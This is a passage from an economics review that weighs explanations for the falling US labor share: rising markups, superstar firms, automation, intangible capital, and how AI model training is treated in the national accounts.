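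3. For each industry and year, they estimate the percentage by which output rises when a company spends 1% more on those inputs. This elasticity averages about 0.85.
4. They multiply the elasticity by sales and divide by the cost of goods sold to get each company's markup, then average the markups, giving companies with larger sales more weight.

The third and fourth steps use the same logic as the formula for the labor share, with the cost of goods sold in place of wages. If the elasticity is 0.85 and a company spends $70 of every $100 of sales on these inputs, its markup is 0.85 × 100 / 70, or 1.21. If the cost drops to $53 and the elasticity doesn't change, the markup rises to 1.60.

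Those two cases are close to what De Loecker and colleagues found. The average markup rose from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in 2016. The median did not change, while the 90th percentile rose from 1.5 to 2.5. About two-thirds of the increase in the average came from sales moving toward companies with high markups, which links the increase to superstar firms. Fixing the elasticity at 0.85 throughout gives a similar rise, so nearly all of the increase reflects a fall in the cost of goods sold relative to sales.

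A company with a high markup may not make a high profit, because it may have large overhead costs to cover. Overhead, which here includes marketing, management and research, rose from 15% to 21% of these companies' total costs. After subtracting overhead and a charge for capital, De Loecker and colleagues find that average profit rose from 1% of sales to 8%, or roughly from 2% of value added to 16%. Under constant returns, that implies a markup rising from 2% to 19%. This matches Barkai's draft, but the two estimates are not fully independent, because both studies tie the charge for capital to market interest rates.

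### How far the objections cut the estimate

Chris Edmond and colleagues argue that the average markup should weight companies by their costs, because weighting by sales exaggerates the importance of high markups. Suppose two companies each sell $100 of goods, and one spends $100 making them while the other spends $50. With constant returns, their markups are 1 and 2, and the sales-weighted average is 1.5. Together they sell $200 of goods that cost $150, so the cost-weighted average is 1.33. This average is the better guide to the labor share because it determines how much of total income is left for workers. De Loecker and colleagues show that weighting by the cost of goods sold roughly halves the increase in the average markup. They keep sales weights to capture the shift of business toward high-markup companies, which is reasonable for studying market power.

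James Traina objects that the cost of goods sold leaves out marketing and management, on which large companies spend heavily. If companies moved spending from production to marketing, the measured markup would rise even if prices and total costs had not changed. Including these expenses reduces the increase to about 10 points. De Loecker and colleagues reply that much overhead does not vary with output, so Traina's measure is closer to a profit rate than a markup. When they treat overhead as a separate input in production, the average markup still rises by about 30 points.

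| Version of the average markup | 1980 | 2016 | Proportional rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Loecker and colleagues' main estimate, weighted by sales | 1.21 | 1.61 | 33% |
| Weighted by cost of goods sold | about 1.15 | about 1.35 | 17% |
| Overhead as a separate input, weighted by sales | about 1.0 | about 1.3 | 30% |
| Traina's measure, with marketing and management in variable costs | 1.08 | 1.18 | 9% |

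Barkai raised a different problem, that markups of 1.6 imply impossible profits. He calculated that, even with sizable economies of scale, they would make pure profit 81% of value added in 2014. Workers received 58% that year, so profit could not have exceeded 42%. De Loecker and colleagues answer that the average markup should not be treated as a typical company's. Uncorrected, the 2016 markup implies profits of 38% of sales. Allowing for overhead reduces this to 20%, and calculating profits company by company brings it down to 5%, a little below the 8% in their data. That reply resolves the contradiction, but it also means that only a small part of the 61% markup is profit, and the rest pays for overhead or comes from averaging.

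Markup estimates can depend on which input is used to calculate them, which raises doubts about whether the method works at all. In principle, wages and materials should give the same markup for a given company. Grossman and Oberfield report that Devesh Raval found the two versions negatively correlated across firms, with opposite trends over time. When Ulrich Doraszelski and Jordi Jaumandreu compared exporters with importers, which group had the higher markups depended on the input they used. De Loecker and colleagues did find similar increases in markups with both inputs in census data on American manufacturing, so the conflict does not appear everywhere. But where it does, the choice of input can reverse the estimated trend, which makes it a more serious problem than the disputes over weights and overhead.

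### How automation can look like market power

Grossman and Oberfield suggest a reason for such conflicts. De Loecker and colleagues let the elasticity differ between industries and years, but not between companies in the same industry. If large companies automate faster than small ones, the method will count part of the change in technology as a change in markups.

In a hypothetical industry, a large company makes three-quarters of the sales and a small one makes the rest. Both spend 70% of their sales on the cost of goods sold and have an elasticity of 0.84, so their markups are 1.2. The large company then buys machines that take over production work. Its cost of goods sold falls to 55% of sales and its elasticity to 0.66, so its markup is still 1.2. An economist who now gives both companies an elasticity of 0.75 will calculate a markup of 1.36 for the large one and 1.07 for the small one.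 The sales-weighted average rises from 1.20 to 1.29, even though neither company's markup has changed.

This error would make measured markups rise at the top of the distribution, where De Loecker and colleagues found the increase. But it should also lower the measured markups of ordinary companies, and the median held steady. Automation would normally raise capital costs too, and capital's share of total cost stayed fairly constant in their data. The error probably accounts for some of the estimated rise but not all of it, unless the new capital is a kind that company accounts don't record.

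### What record profits in 2026 show

Barkai's series ends in 2014 and De Loecker and colleagues' in 2016. For later years, corporate profits in the national accounts give a rougher indication. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers*, citing the Wall Street Journal columnist Greg Ip, reports that between 1980 and the third quarter of 2025, employees' pay and benefits fell from 58% to 51.4% of gross domestic income, while corporate profits rose from 7.2% to 11.7%. Roytburg (2026), in the Fortune article *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*, puts profits at a record 14.9% of GDP in the second quarter of 2026. The 11.7% and 14.9% figures probably use different definitions, such as before and after tax, so the gap between them is not evidence of a jump. The 14.9% also predates the revisions that raised the labor share for the same quarter.

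These figures show that corporations' owners receive more of the country's income, but they do not separate pure profit from the normal return on shareholders' money. A company that uses its own cash to double its data centers needs higher profits just to earn the normal return on them. When a company pays off its debts, the money it used to pay in interest becomes profit, even if its prices and other costs stay the same.

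Changes in interest rates make the comparison with earlier years harder. In Barkai's 2014 figures, each percentage point added to the required return on capital raises the capital share by nearly 2 points and lowers the pure profit share by the same amount. Roytburg reports that long-term borrowing has become more expensive. Unless expected inflation has risen as much, a given accounting profit contains less pure profit now than in 2014.

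Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the record margins largely predate AI. He attributes them to a decade of automation, restrained hiring and capital spending. If he is right, automation contributed to record profits, but market power may have too, because companies that keep such savings for years must have some protection from competition.

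### How much of the fall markups can explain

If labor's elasticity had not changed, markups on value added would have had to rise by about 12% to explain the 11% fall in the labor share among the corporations Barkai studied. He estimates that they rose by 15%, which is more than enough. If the required return on capital is instead held constant, the same data imply a rise of only about 3%, a quarter of what is needed. The true rise probably lies between these two estimates.

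The company data allow a separate check. De Loecker and colleagues find that when a company's markup is 10% higher, its labor share is 2–2.4% lower, while the formula predicts a drop of about 9%. The gap may exist partly because some of the markup pays managers and sales staff, whose salaries are labor income. Poor data may also contribute, since fewer than a tenth of the observations include total pay, and errors in measured markups would make the relationship look weaker than it is. For a 17–33% rise in markups, their estimate implies a fall in the labor share of about 3–7%, or roughly 30–60% of the decline in Barkai's sector. This is only a rough guide, because comparisons between companies cannot capture changes in the national wage.

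The timing doesn't fit well with markups as the main cause of the falling labor share. The average markup estimated by De Loecker and colleagues had already made half of its total rise by 1996, from 1.21 to 1.41, while the official labor share stayed around 63%. The markup rose by only 5 points between 1996 and 2006, although the labor share began to fall in the 2000s. The markup then rose by 15 points over the next decade, when the labor share was mostly steady. If markups pushed the labor share down throughout, something else must have held it up before 2000 and pulled it down soon afterward.

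A reasonable estimate is that rising markups caused a third to a half of the fall in the labor share between the early 1980s and the mid-2010s. They could explain all of it only if the return that investors require fell as far as Barkai assumes, and even then the timing would not match.

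## What part do superstar firms play?

The average markup rose largely because sales moved toward companies with high markups, and the labor share can fall in a similar way. If sales move to firms that pay out little of their income to workers, the national labor share falls even if no firm reduces its own. These firms, which economists call superstars, are very productive and take a large and rising part of their industry's sales.

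Suppose an industry has an ordinary firm that pays 70% of its value added to workers and a superstar that pays 40%. At first the ordinary firm is four times as large, and later the two are the same size.

| | Ordinary firm | Superstar | Whole industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value added, before | $80 | $20 | $100 |
| Labor share, before | 70% | 40% | 64% |
| Value added, after | $50 | $50 | $100 |
| Labor share, after | 71% | 41% | 56% |

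Each firm ends up paying workers a slightly larger share, but the industry's labor share falls by 8 points. To separate the within-firm effect from the reallocation effect, economists compare the industry's share with the simple average of its firms' shares, which ignores firm size. The simple average rises from 55% to 56%, so the within-firm effect is +1 point. The industry's share starts 9 points above the simple average because the firm with the higher labor share starts out larger. It ends equal to the simple average, so the reallocation effect is −9 points.

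### Evidence from the Economic Census

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, applied this method to the US Economic Census, which surveys businesses every five years. Their data run from 1982 to 2012 and cover 676 industries in six sectors that account for about 80% of employment and GDP. In manufacturing, the share of value added going to pay and benefits fell by 18.5 points. Among firms that survived from one census to the next, the simple average labor share fell by only 0.2 points, while reallocation among them lowered the total by 18.7. Firms that closed tended to have high labor shares, so their exit lowered the total by another 5.5 points, but new firms also had high labor shares and added 5.9.

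The census does not record value added outside manufacturing, so Autor and colleagues used payroll as a percentage of sales to compare all six sectors. This measure is rougher because sales include the cost of goods that a firm buys from others. Figures are changes in percentage points, and some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Sector | Simple average of surviving firms | Reallocation among surviving firms | Entry and exit | Total |
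|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing, 1982–2012 | −1.7 | −4.5 | −0.5 | −6.7 |
| Retail, 1982–2012 | +4.4 | −5.4 | +0.2 | −0.9 |
| Wholesale, 1982–2012 | +4.7 | −4.6 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Services, 1982–2012 | +1.7 | −0.8 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Utilities and transportation, 1992–2012 | +0.4 | −3.3 | +1.1 | −1.8 |
| Finance, 1992–2012 | +4.9 | −0.8 | −0.9 | +3.3 |

Reallocation among firms lowered labor's share in every sector, while the simple average of firms' labor shares rose in every sector except manufacturing. A cause that affected all firms alike, such as a general rise in markups, would have lowered the simple average too.

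Labor shares also fell most in the industries where sales became most concentrated in the largest firms. In manufacturing, when the 20 largest firms gained 10 percentage points of their industry's sales over five years, payroll's share of value added typically fell by about 2.3 points. In all six sectors, the labor share tended to fall as concentration rose. This link disappears in manufacturing if one measures concentration by employment rather than sales, because the leading firms gained sales without hiring in proportion.

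Autor and colleagues attribute the shift mainly to technology and tougher competition. For example, when buyers can easily compare prices online, more of them choose the most efficient seller. Tougher competition lowers every firm's markup, which raises labor shares, but it also moves business to the efficient firms, which have higher markups and therefore lower labor shares. In their model, the second effect outweighs the first only if a few firms are so far ahead that productivity is more unequal than under a Pareto distribution, a standard description of very unequal quantities. If productivity follows a Pareto distribution, the two effects cancel.

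As support, they show that industries that became more concentrated had faster growth in patents and output per worker, and that concentration also rose in Europe, where antitrust enforcement was stricter. However, the correlations between rising concentration and growth in patents, output per worker and overall productivity in manufacturing are weak, between 0.06 and 0.13 when they measure concentration by the four largest firms.

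The slowdown in national productivity growth from the mid-2000s is harder to reconcile with this account, because a shift of sales to the most productive firms should have raised growth. Autor and colleagues suggest that leading firms' advantages may be small, or that their techniques now spread more slowly to rivals. They find some evidence for slower spread, since concentration rose more in industries where other inventors became slower to cite new patents. But if rivals can't copy a leading firm, it has some protection from competition, so this explanation makes superstar firms more like firms with ordinary market power.

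Using the link between concentration and labor shares, they estimate that rising concentration explains about half of the fall in payroll's share of sales outside finance. In manufacturing it explains only a tenth over the whole period, although reallocation accounts for most of the fall there. They call these estimates "highly speculative". The gap in manufacturing suggests that most of what the method counts as reallocation there did not come from the largest firms taking over their industries.

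### Plants that grew as their labor shares fell

The reallocation effect can also include a fall in a plant's own labor share as it grows, as a second example shows. Two plants start at the same size, each with a labor share of 64%. One has a hit product, so its value added rises from $50 to $75 and its labor share falls to 48%. The other shrinks to $25 and its labor share rises to 80%. The industry's labor share falls from 64% to 56%, as in the first example. The simple average stays at 64%, so the method counts the entire fall as reallocation, even though neither plant started with a low labor share.

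Kehrig and Vincent (2021), in *The Micro-Level Anatomy of the Labor Share Decline*, found that American manufacturing looks more like the second example. In census records of individual plants from 1967 to 2012, the manufacturing labor share fell from 61% to 41%, while the typical plant's labor share rose by more than 3 points. By 2012, plants with labor shares below 32% produced half of the value added, but employment had hardly shifted toward them.

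To see how this happened, they followed plants that stayed open throughout, whose combined labor share fell by 22 points between 1982 and 2012. They then recalculated the decline in two ways. Holding each plant's part of total value added at its 1982 level, while letting labor shares change as they did, gives a fall of only 4 points, so plants that were already large did not cause most of the decline. Holding labor shares at their 1982 levels, while letting plants grow or shrink as they did, gives a rise of 5 points, so value added did not shift toward plants that had low labor shares in 1982. Nearly all of the decline came from plants that gained business while their own labor shares fell.

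The plants in this exercise produced only about a twelfth of manufacturing value added. But when Kehrig and Vincent included every plant, using the starting labor share for those that opened later, growth by plants with low initial labor shares still explained just 1 point of a 19-point fall.

Kehrig and Vincent also found that low labor shares rarely last. A plant whose labor share was in the lowest fifth of its industry had a 58% chance of leaving that group within five years. Compared with other plants, its labor share typically fell by 18 points in the five years before it was in the group and recovered by about 15 points in the next five. They call such plants "shooting stars". Their results also hold for whole firms. Size lasts longer than a low labor share, and large companies have become more likely to stay large. Autor and colleagues report that 82% of the 500 largest listed American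 firms in 2015 had been in the top 500 five years earlier, up from 66% in 2000.

Low-labor-share plants paid about the same wages as other plants in their industry and state, so employers' power over wages is unlikely to explain their low labor shares. Their value added per worker was 2.8 times as high as other plants', partly because they charged more. For products measured in physical units, such as tons of a chemical, they charged about 21% more than other plants did for the same product, and their prices had risen as their labor shares fell. Cheaper production would normally lower prices, so Kehrig and Vincent conclude that strong demand, perhaps for a popular brand or a new product, caused much of the change. The usable price data cover only about 4% of product records, mostly for simple goods, and some of the premium may reflect better quality.

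### Why a large firm's labor share can be low

In the labor share formula, a low share can come from a low elasticity or a high markup. Suppose the ordinary firm in the first example has an elasticity of 0.84 and a markup of 1.2, which gives a labor share of 70%. The superstar's 40% could come from the same elasticity and a markup of 2.1, or from the same markup and an elasticity of 0.48 if machines do much of the work.

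Large firms may automate more because they can spread the fixed cost over more sales. Suppose a parcel-sorting system costs $1 million to design and install, whatever the volume, and saves $2 a parcel. A firm that ships 100,000 parcels a year would recover the cost in five years, while one that ships 5 million would recover it in about five weeks.

Hubmer and Restrepo's *Not a Typical Firm* (2023, published in a journal in 2026) presents evidence that large firms automate more than smaller ones. In a Census Bureau survey of 300,000 firms for 2016–2018, the largest 1% of firms in each industry were 1.7 times as likely to use automation technology as firms somewhat above the middle in size, and three times as likely to use robots. Hubmer and Restrepo also estimated the percentage increase in output when listed companies add 1% more capital. This elasticity rose from 0.11 in 1960–1979 to 0.31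 in 2000–2016 for the largest manufacturers, and from 0.09 to 0.17 for the largest firms in other sectors.

These estimates address the problem that automation by large firms can look like a rising markup. When Hubmer and Restrepo let the elasticity differ between large and small companies, the average manufacturing markup did not rise. They also cite work by Lucia Foster and colleagues, who found no increase in manufacturing markups in plant data for 1972–2014 after allowing for similar differences in technology. Outside manufacturing, Hubmer and Restrepo find that sales moved to high-markup firms, which lowered the labor share by 6%.

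### Separating automation from high markups

Hubmer and Restrepo built a model in which a firm pays a fixed cost for each task it automates. As capital becomes cheaper, large and growing firms pay that cost and their labor shares fall. Smaller firms keep using people, and labor becomes a larger part of their costs because wages rise and tasks are poor substitutes. The economy's labor share can therefore fall while the typical firm's rises, without any change in markups.

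They then added competition of the kind Autor and colleagues describe. Each firm can reach more customers, which lowers individual markups but moves sales to large firms with high ones. For each sector, they chose the size of the two changes so that the model reproduced the fall in the labor share, the rise in concentration and the fall in capital prices, which they put at about two-thirds in manufacturing. Running the model with one change at a time gives these results for 1982–2012, in percentage points:

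| Change in the labor share | Manufacturing | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | −19.9 | −12.7 |
| Only cheaper capital | −20.9 | −12.2 |
| Only wider access to customers | +0.4 | −2.2 |

Reallocation to high-markup firms caused almost none of the fall in the labor share in manufacturing and a modest part of it in retail. The effect was larger in retail because concentration rose much more there. The four largest firms' share of sales in the average industry rose from 15% to 29% in retail, but only from 40% to 46% in manufacturing. Retail productivity is also further from a Pareto distribution, so the shift toward efficient firms outweighs the fall in each firm's markup. In wholesale, utilities and transportation, wider access to customers again had little effect on the labor share.

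The model also reproduces facts that Hubmer and Restrepo did not build into it. The median manufacturer's labor share rises by 3.6 points, compared with 3.0 in the data. Most of the decline in the aggregate labor share comes from firms that grew while their own labor shares fell, as Kehrig and Vincent found. In the model, firms automate when they expand and also raise their markups.

However, Hubmer and Restrepo find a large role for automation partly because of how they set up the exercise. They use the fall in the labor share itself to infer how much capital improved at tasks that people used to do, because price indexes only measure how much cheaper capital became on average. If weaker antitrust enforcement or a loss of bargaining power lowered the labor share, their method would count the effect as automation. They describe the results of the simpler version of their model, with constant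 markups, as "possibility results".

The high prices in Kehrig and Vincent's data also fit the model poorly, since plants that automate should be able to charge less. Hubmer and Restrepo reply that the model could include changes in demand for individual firms' products. They also note that a firm's labor share can fall temporarily even when the national share is stable, so such falls aren't evidence of what caused the national decline. Their reply is convincing about the timing but doesn't explain the high prices.

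The case that automation lowered the labor share is strongest in manufacturing, where markup estimates that allow for differences in technology show no increase. The earlier estimate that markups explain a third to a half of the national decline is therefore probably too high for manufacturing. Based on the estimates that allow for differences in technology, markups could explain more of the decline in other sectors.

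### Has concentration risen at all?

The concentration figures that Autor and colleagues and Hubmer and Restrepo use measure the largest firms' share of domestic firms' national sales in each census industry. These industries may not match buyers' choices. Metal cans and plastic bottles, for example, belong to separate industries, although a drinks company can use either. Lanier Benkard and colleagues instead grouped consumer products by what buyers can choose between. They found that concentration in these narrow markets was often high but fell between 1994 and 2019. It rose only when they combined the markets into broad sectors. They suggest that efficient firms expanded into one another's markets.

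Mary Amiti and Sebastian Heise added foreign firms' sales to those of American manufacturers and found that concentration stayed roughly constant between 1992 and 2012. This weakens the claim that buyers of manufactured goods had fewer sellers to choose from, but it has less effect on the link between concentration and labor shares. When Autor and colleagues controlled for import growth, a 10-point gain in market share by an industry's four largest firms was associated with a 1.6-point fall in the labor share, compared with 1.9 points without the control. Imports also matter little in retail and services, where few sales come from abroad.

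In those sectors, geography is the more serious question because most people shop near home. Esteban Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues used a commercial database of business locations and found that local concentration fell between 1990 and 2014 while national concentration rose. Suppose ten towns of equal size each have one local shop, and a national chain opens a store in every town and takes half the trade. The largest seller's share of sales rises from 10% to 50% nationally but falls from 100% to 50% in each town. If the chain pays a smaller share of its income to workers than the local shops do, the labor share falls even though shoppers in every town have more choice.

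## How much of the missing labor income goes to intangible capital?

A national chain can open a shop in a new town cheaply partly because it already has a brand, stock-control software and a proven way of running shops. Intangible capital consists of lasting assets like these that have no physical form, including patents, designs, customer lists and data. If firms now rely more on these assets, some of the income that workers no longer receive may be a return on what firms spent to create them.

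Intangibles, unlike machines, can be used in many places at once (Crouzet, Eberly and colleagues, 2022, *The Economics of Intangible Capital*). A truck can drive only one route at a time, but one routing program can direct every truck a company owns, so the program's cost per truck falls as the company grows. Intangibles are also hard to protect, because competitors can copy software, imitate a method or hire away the people who know it unless patents, secrecy or contracts stop them. An intangible earns the most for its owner when it is easy to reuse and hard to copy, like a patented drug formula.

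By one estimate, the intangible assets of listed American companies grew much faster than their physical assets through the 1990s and early 2000s. The ratio of intangible to physical assets stopped rising around 2005.

### How a change in the accounts lowered the labor share

Until 1999, the US national accounts treated software that a business bought as a running cost, like electricity. That year the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the accounts, began counting it as investment. In 2013 it did the same for research and development (R&D) and for original works such as films and books, and it also revised the figures for earlier years. Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng (2020), in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, conclude that this reclassification explains the entire decline of the US labor share over 90 years.

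Suppose a firm sells $102 of goods, spends $2 on software and pays its workers $60. The old rule subtracts software as a cost, so value added is $100 and the labor share is 60%. The new rule doesn't subtract it, so value added is $102 and the labor share is 58.8%. Years later the firm sells $110, spends $10 on software and still pays $60. The labor share is still 60% under the old rule, but 54.5% under the new one. The share under the new rule has dropped more than 4 points, although the workers earn the same and the owners still have $40 left after paying for the software.

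Business investment in intellectual property did grow in this way, from 1% of value added in 1947 to 5% in 2017. The labor shares below are calculated from dollar figures for private industries in a 2019 draft by Koh and colleagues. These shares count only employees' pay, so they are lower than the official series, which also includes an estimate of labor income for the self-employed.

| Treatment of intellectual property | Labor share, 1947 | Labor share, 2017 |
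|---|---|---|
| Running cost (old rule) | 51.5% | 52.3% |
| Investment, with all the income credited to capital (current rule) | 51.1% | 49.8% |
| Investment, with 59% of the income credited to labor | 51.6% | 52.7% |

The last row reflects Koh and colleagues' argument that the Bureau is wrong to credit all the income to capital. Founders and employees own, on average, 52% of a start-up during its early funding rounds, and the accounts don't count some kinds of stock options as pay. The 59% is the share of R&D spending that goes to researchers' wages. With that split, the labor share shows no downward trend.

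However, the accounts already include researchers' salaries in employees' pay. Crediting labor with 59% of the income as well makes sense only if employees own about that much of what they create. In 2017 this would have added about $490 billion of unrecorded labor income, or nearly 6% of recorded pay. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that costs may not match ownership, but they report a similar result using data on the shares that listed companies give to executives and research staff. Karabarbounis defends the current rule because the later returns belong to the owners.

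The same choice affects estimates of how easily capital replaces labor. When Koh and colleagues credit all the income to capital, they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 1.05 for the whole economy and 1.09 for corporations. When they credit part of it to labor, they can't distinguish the elasticity from one. With an elasticity of one, cheaper capital would not lower the labor share.

### Why the change explains little of the recent fall

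Koh and colleagues fit one straight line through many decades of data. Barkai (2021), in *The Decline of the Labor Share is not Explained by the Capitalization*, objects that the labor share was mostly stable for much of that time and fell only from the early 1980s. When he examines the later period separately, he finds a decline whether or not intellectual property counts as investment. Koh and colleagues themselves say that the accounting change does not seem to explain the peak around 2000 or the drop that followed.

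A rough calculation supports Barkai. If investment in intellectual property were at its 2017 rate, returning to the old rule would raise the official labor share in the third quarter of 2026 from 53.0% to about 55.7%. Reaching the 63.9% of early 2000 would require such investment to equal a fifth of output under the old rule, four times the 2017 rate. Even that understates the amount needed, because the calculation assumes there was no such investment in 2000.

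The effect almost disappears after subtracting depreciation. In 2017 businesses invested $829 billion in intellectual property, but existing software and research lost $714 billion in value. Labor's net share in private industries is therefore 59.1% under the old rule and 58.6% under the new one. *Capitalization of Intellectual Property Products Does Not Explain the Decline* (Barkai, Nallareddy and Ogneva, 2025) finds the same pattern in national and industry data. The net share has still fallen in recent decades.

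Andrew Atkeson avoids the problem by defining capital income as what companies pay out to investors plus corporate taxes. Grossman and Oberfield report that this measure, like the one Koh and colleagues use, puts the recent labor share below its level in the 1970s and 1980s but within its longer historical range. But the result depends on how much companies choose to invest and how much they pay out. If an economy produces $100, pays workers $60 and invests $20, labor receives 75% of the remaining $80. If companies cut investment to $10 and pay out the difference, labor's share drops to 67% with no change in production or pay.

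The accounting change therefore lowered the labor share in private industries by about 2 points between 1947 and 2017, which is a meaningful part of the postwar decline but a small part of the fall since 2000.

### Income that no measured input explains

The national accounts still omit many intangibles, such as brands and ways of organizing work. Income from them shows up as profit with no matching asset. This uncounted capital is one of three possible sources of factorless income, along with pure profit and an error in the assumed return on capital.

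Barkai's study of profits found that uncounted intangible capital could explain most of the remainder only if it were worth much more than all the capital in the national accounts. To see why, suppose a firm owns $100 of designs that the accounts ignore. Investors require a 6% return and designs lose 20% of their value each year, so the firm's true capital costs are $26 higher than the accounts show. But if its stock of designs grows by 4% a year, the firm also creates $24 of new designs, which the accounts deduct as an expense instead of counting as output. Correcting both errors reduces pure profit by only $2.

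At that rate, the firm would need $675 of uncounted designs to remove the $13.50 increase in pure profit that Barkai estimated per $100 of value added. The measured capital in his 2014 figures is about $190. Even if the stock of designs didn't grow, the firm would need $225 of them.

Barkai attributes the missing labor income to pure profit because, in his model, only higher markups can lower the labor share and the capital share together. But his estimate of the capital share falls mainly because of the required return he assumes.

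Crouzet and Eberly (2023), in *Rents and Intangible Capital*, estimate the cost of capital differently, using companies' profits, investment and market values. They try to explain why listed companies' rate of investment has fallen since the mid-1980s. Over that time, the companies' market value roughly tripled relative to their physical capital, which should have encouraged them to buy more of it. Investors could be paying partly for intangibles and partly for pure profit, which a company can't increase just by buying another machine.

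When only R&D counts as intangible capital, intangibles and the pure profit they earn explain about 40% of the gap between market values and investment since 1990. Among listed companies, adding an estimate of the value of their organization raises the explained share to two-thirds by 2015 and cuts estimated pure profit as a share of value added roughly in half. Crouzet and Eberly find that pure profit rose, but by less than Barkai did. One reason the rise was smaller is that intangibles lose value quickly, so as they become a larger part of capital, the average cost of capital falls less than interest rates do.

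This evidence suggests that the required return probably fell by less than Barkai assumes and that some of the remaining gap is pure profit, much of it earned on intangibles. Crouzet and Eberly attribute most of the gap in technology and health care to pure profit on intangibles. In manufacturing, the gap is small, and both pure profit and intangibles declined.

### How intangibles can create market power

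Suppose several delivery companies each spend $10 to serve a customer and charge $10. A program that costs $2 million a year would cut the cost per customer to $6. The program would pay off only for companies with more than 500,000 customers. If a company with a million customers buys it and keeps its price at $10, its markup is 1.67. Half of the $4 million it saves pays for the program, and the other half is pure profit. If the program cost $4 million instead, the markup would be the same, but the company would make no pure profit.

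With the $2 million program, the company can cut its price to $8 without losing money, which makes it hard for newcomers to compete. De Ridder (2024), in *Market Power and Innovation in the Intangible Economy*, models software and other intangibles as lowering the cost of each extra unit but raising fixed costs. Companies that adopt them heavily gain an advantage, which discourages others from entering. Estimated on French and American company data, the model can explain rising market power, fewer new businesses and slower productivity growth. Intangibles raise productivity at first but later slow its growth. Crouzet and colleagues add that intangibles can concentrate an industry even when no firm earns pure profit, because it is wasteful for many firms to pay for the same asset separately.

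### Is an AI model an investment or a barrier to competition?

A trained AI model is a clear example of intangible capital. After paying for the research, data and computing that produced the model, a developer can run copies of it on any number of machines.

Much of that spending never appears as an asset in company accounts, because accounting standards keep knowledge that a company creates itself off its balance sheet (Ewens, Peters and Wang 2019, *Measuring Intangible Capital with Market Prices*). If training counts as creating such knowledge, a developer's profits look too low while its training spending is rising, and its later returns look too high relative to its recorded assets.

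The national accounts would do the opposite if they class training as software or R&D, as seems natural. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion from customers. It pays its staff $3 billion, including $2 billion for training new models, and buys $6 billion of computing from other companies, including $4 billion for training. If training counts as a running cost, value added is $4 billion and the labor share is 75%. If it counts as investment, the $6 billion spent on training is added to output, so value added is $10 billion and the labor share is 30%, although nobody's pay has changed. If the models become obsolete within a year, depreciation cancels the $6 billion and labor's share of net value added is 75% again.

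A boom in AI training can therefore lower the official labor share before AI replaces any workers. If training spending rose by 1% of business output, the share would fall by about half a percentage point. The Bureau values software and research that companies produce for themselves at cost plus a margin, so a failed model would add as much to measured output as a successful one with the same budget. The accounts count software, R&D and original works as intellectual property, but not data, so income that a company earns from records of its users' behavior may have no matching asset. Economists who subtract only the cost of measured capital would count that income as pure profit.

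Whether a model's income is a normal return depends on how easily rivals can produce an equivalent one. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and stays useful for two years, and investors require a 10% return. It has to earn about $576 million a year after running costs. If several companies can train similar models, competition should push earnings toward that level. If exclusive data or customers who can't easily switch allow the developer to earn $900 million a year, the extra $324 million a year is pure profit. The training cost can also deter rivals, since a newcomer must spend its $1 billion before it knows how far the established developer will cut prices.

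These estimates depend heavily on assumptions that outsiders can rarely check. If the model lasts four years instead of two, it needs to earn only $315 million a year, and earnings of $576 million would include a large pure profit. If the developer trains one failure for every success, each successful model has to earn about $1.15 billion a year, and earning $900 million would mean a loss. Crouzet and colleagues warn that the returns on successful patented inventions likewise look excessive if failures are ignored.

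Some of the income from AI models may also go to the people who build them. Crouzet and colleagues note that when knowledge is hard to write down, the employees who hold it can demand part of the returns, often as company stock. Much of that pay appears in the statistics as capital income, so an AI developer's labor share may be higher than measured, although the extra income goes to a small group of highly paid staff.

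## Can the causes of the fall be told apart?

Grossman and Oberfield estimate that the published explanations for the fall in the labor share add up to three or four times the fall itself. Barkai's estimate of rising markups would account for the whole decline among the corporations he studied. Stansbury and Summers (2020), in *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis*, make the same claim for workers' loss of bargaining power. Glover and Short attribute 59% of the decline since 1980 to an aging workforce, reasoning that older workers change jobs less often and so end up paid further below what they produce. Smith and colleagues attribute a third to tax-driven reclassification. These four estimates add up to nearly three times the fall without counting automation or trade, although they cover different periods and sectors.

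### Why the explanations add up to too much

Many of the proposed causes have a common source. Cheaper computing can lead firms to replace staff with software, help large firms outgrow small ones, and make it easier to move work abroad, which weakens unions. Economists who study automation, concentration and unions separately may each measure part of the same effect and credit it to a different cause.

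Grossman and Oberfield also suspect that economists looking for the causes of a fall abandon ideas that predict a rise. Suppose some forces lowered the labor share by 10 points and others raised it by 4. The share would have fallen by 6 points, but research that covered only the downward forces would account for a fall of 10, even if every estimate were right.

Grossman and Oberfield believe such upward forces exist, because the labor share stayed steady for so long while the economy changed so much. For example, inventors have more reason to economize on capital when it takes a larger share of costs, and workers may train for skills that have become scarce. In a VoxEU summary, they cited the labor share's recovery from about 56% in 2013 to 58% in 2020 as a reason not to be too pessimistic. By 2026, however, the share had fallen to about 53%.

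Comparisons between firms or regions also miss changes in the national wage, which was the weakness in Autor and Salomons's estimate for automation. Suppose two industries of equal size each pay 60% of their income to workers, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 0.5. A new technique then makes each hour of work 20% more productive in one of them. If wages didn't change, that industry's labor share would fall to 57.8%.

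But higher productivity raises wages, by about 9.5% if capital is plentiful, and both industries have to pay the higher wage. The labor share ends up at 58.9% in the industry with the new technique and 61.1% in the other, which pays more without becoming more productive. The national share is still 60%.

The technique had no effect on the national labor share, but an economist comparing the two industries would find that it lowers the labor share by 2.2 points. Since half the economy adopted it, the economist might conclude that it lowered the national share by 1.1 points. Automation does lower the national share, because it moves tasks from people to machines. Higher wages undo only part of this fall if the elasticity is below one, and add to it if the elasticity is above one.

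### Testing several causes at once

*Disentangling Various Explanations for the Declining Labor Share* (Harrison, 2024) uses company records from France, Germany, Hungary, South Korea and Sweden for 1995–2019 to test four explanations together: technology, intangible assets, concentration and trade. If earlier studies had credited one cause with the effects of another, each estimate should shrink when all four enter the same calculation. The estimates barely changed, and Harrison concludes that studying one cause at a time did not lead economists to overstate each cause's effect.

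This answers only part of the criticism. Harrison's calculations remove anything that affects all firms in a given year, so they miss changes in the national wage. The results also depend on the method. When Harrison compared five-year changes, only exports still had a statistically significant link to industries' labor shares. The data exclude the United States.

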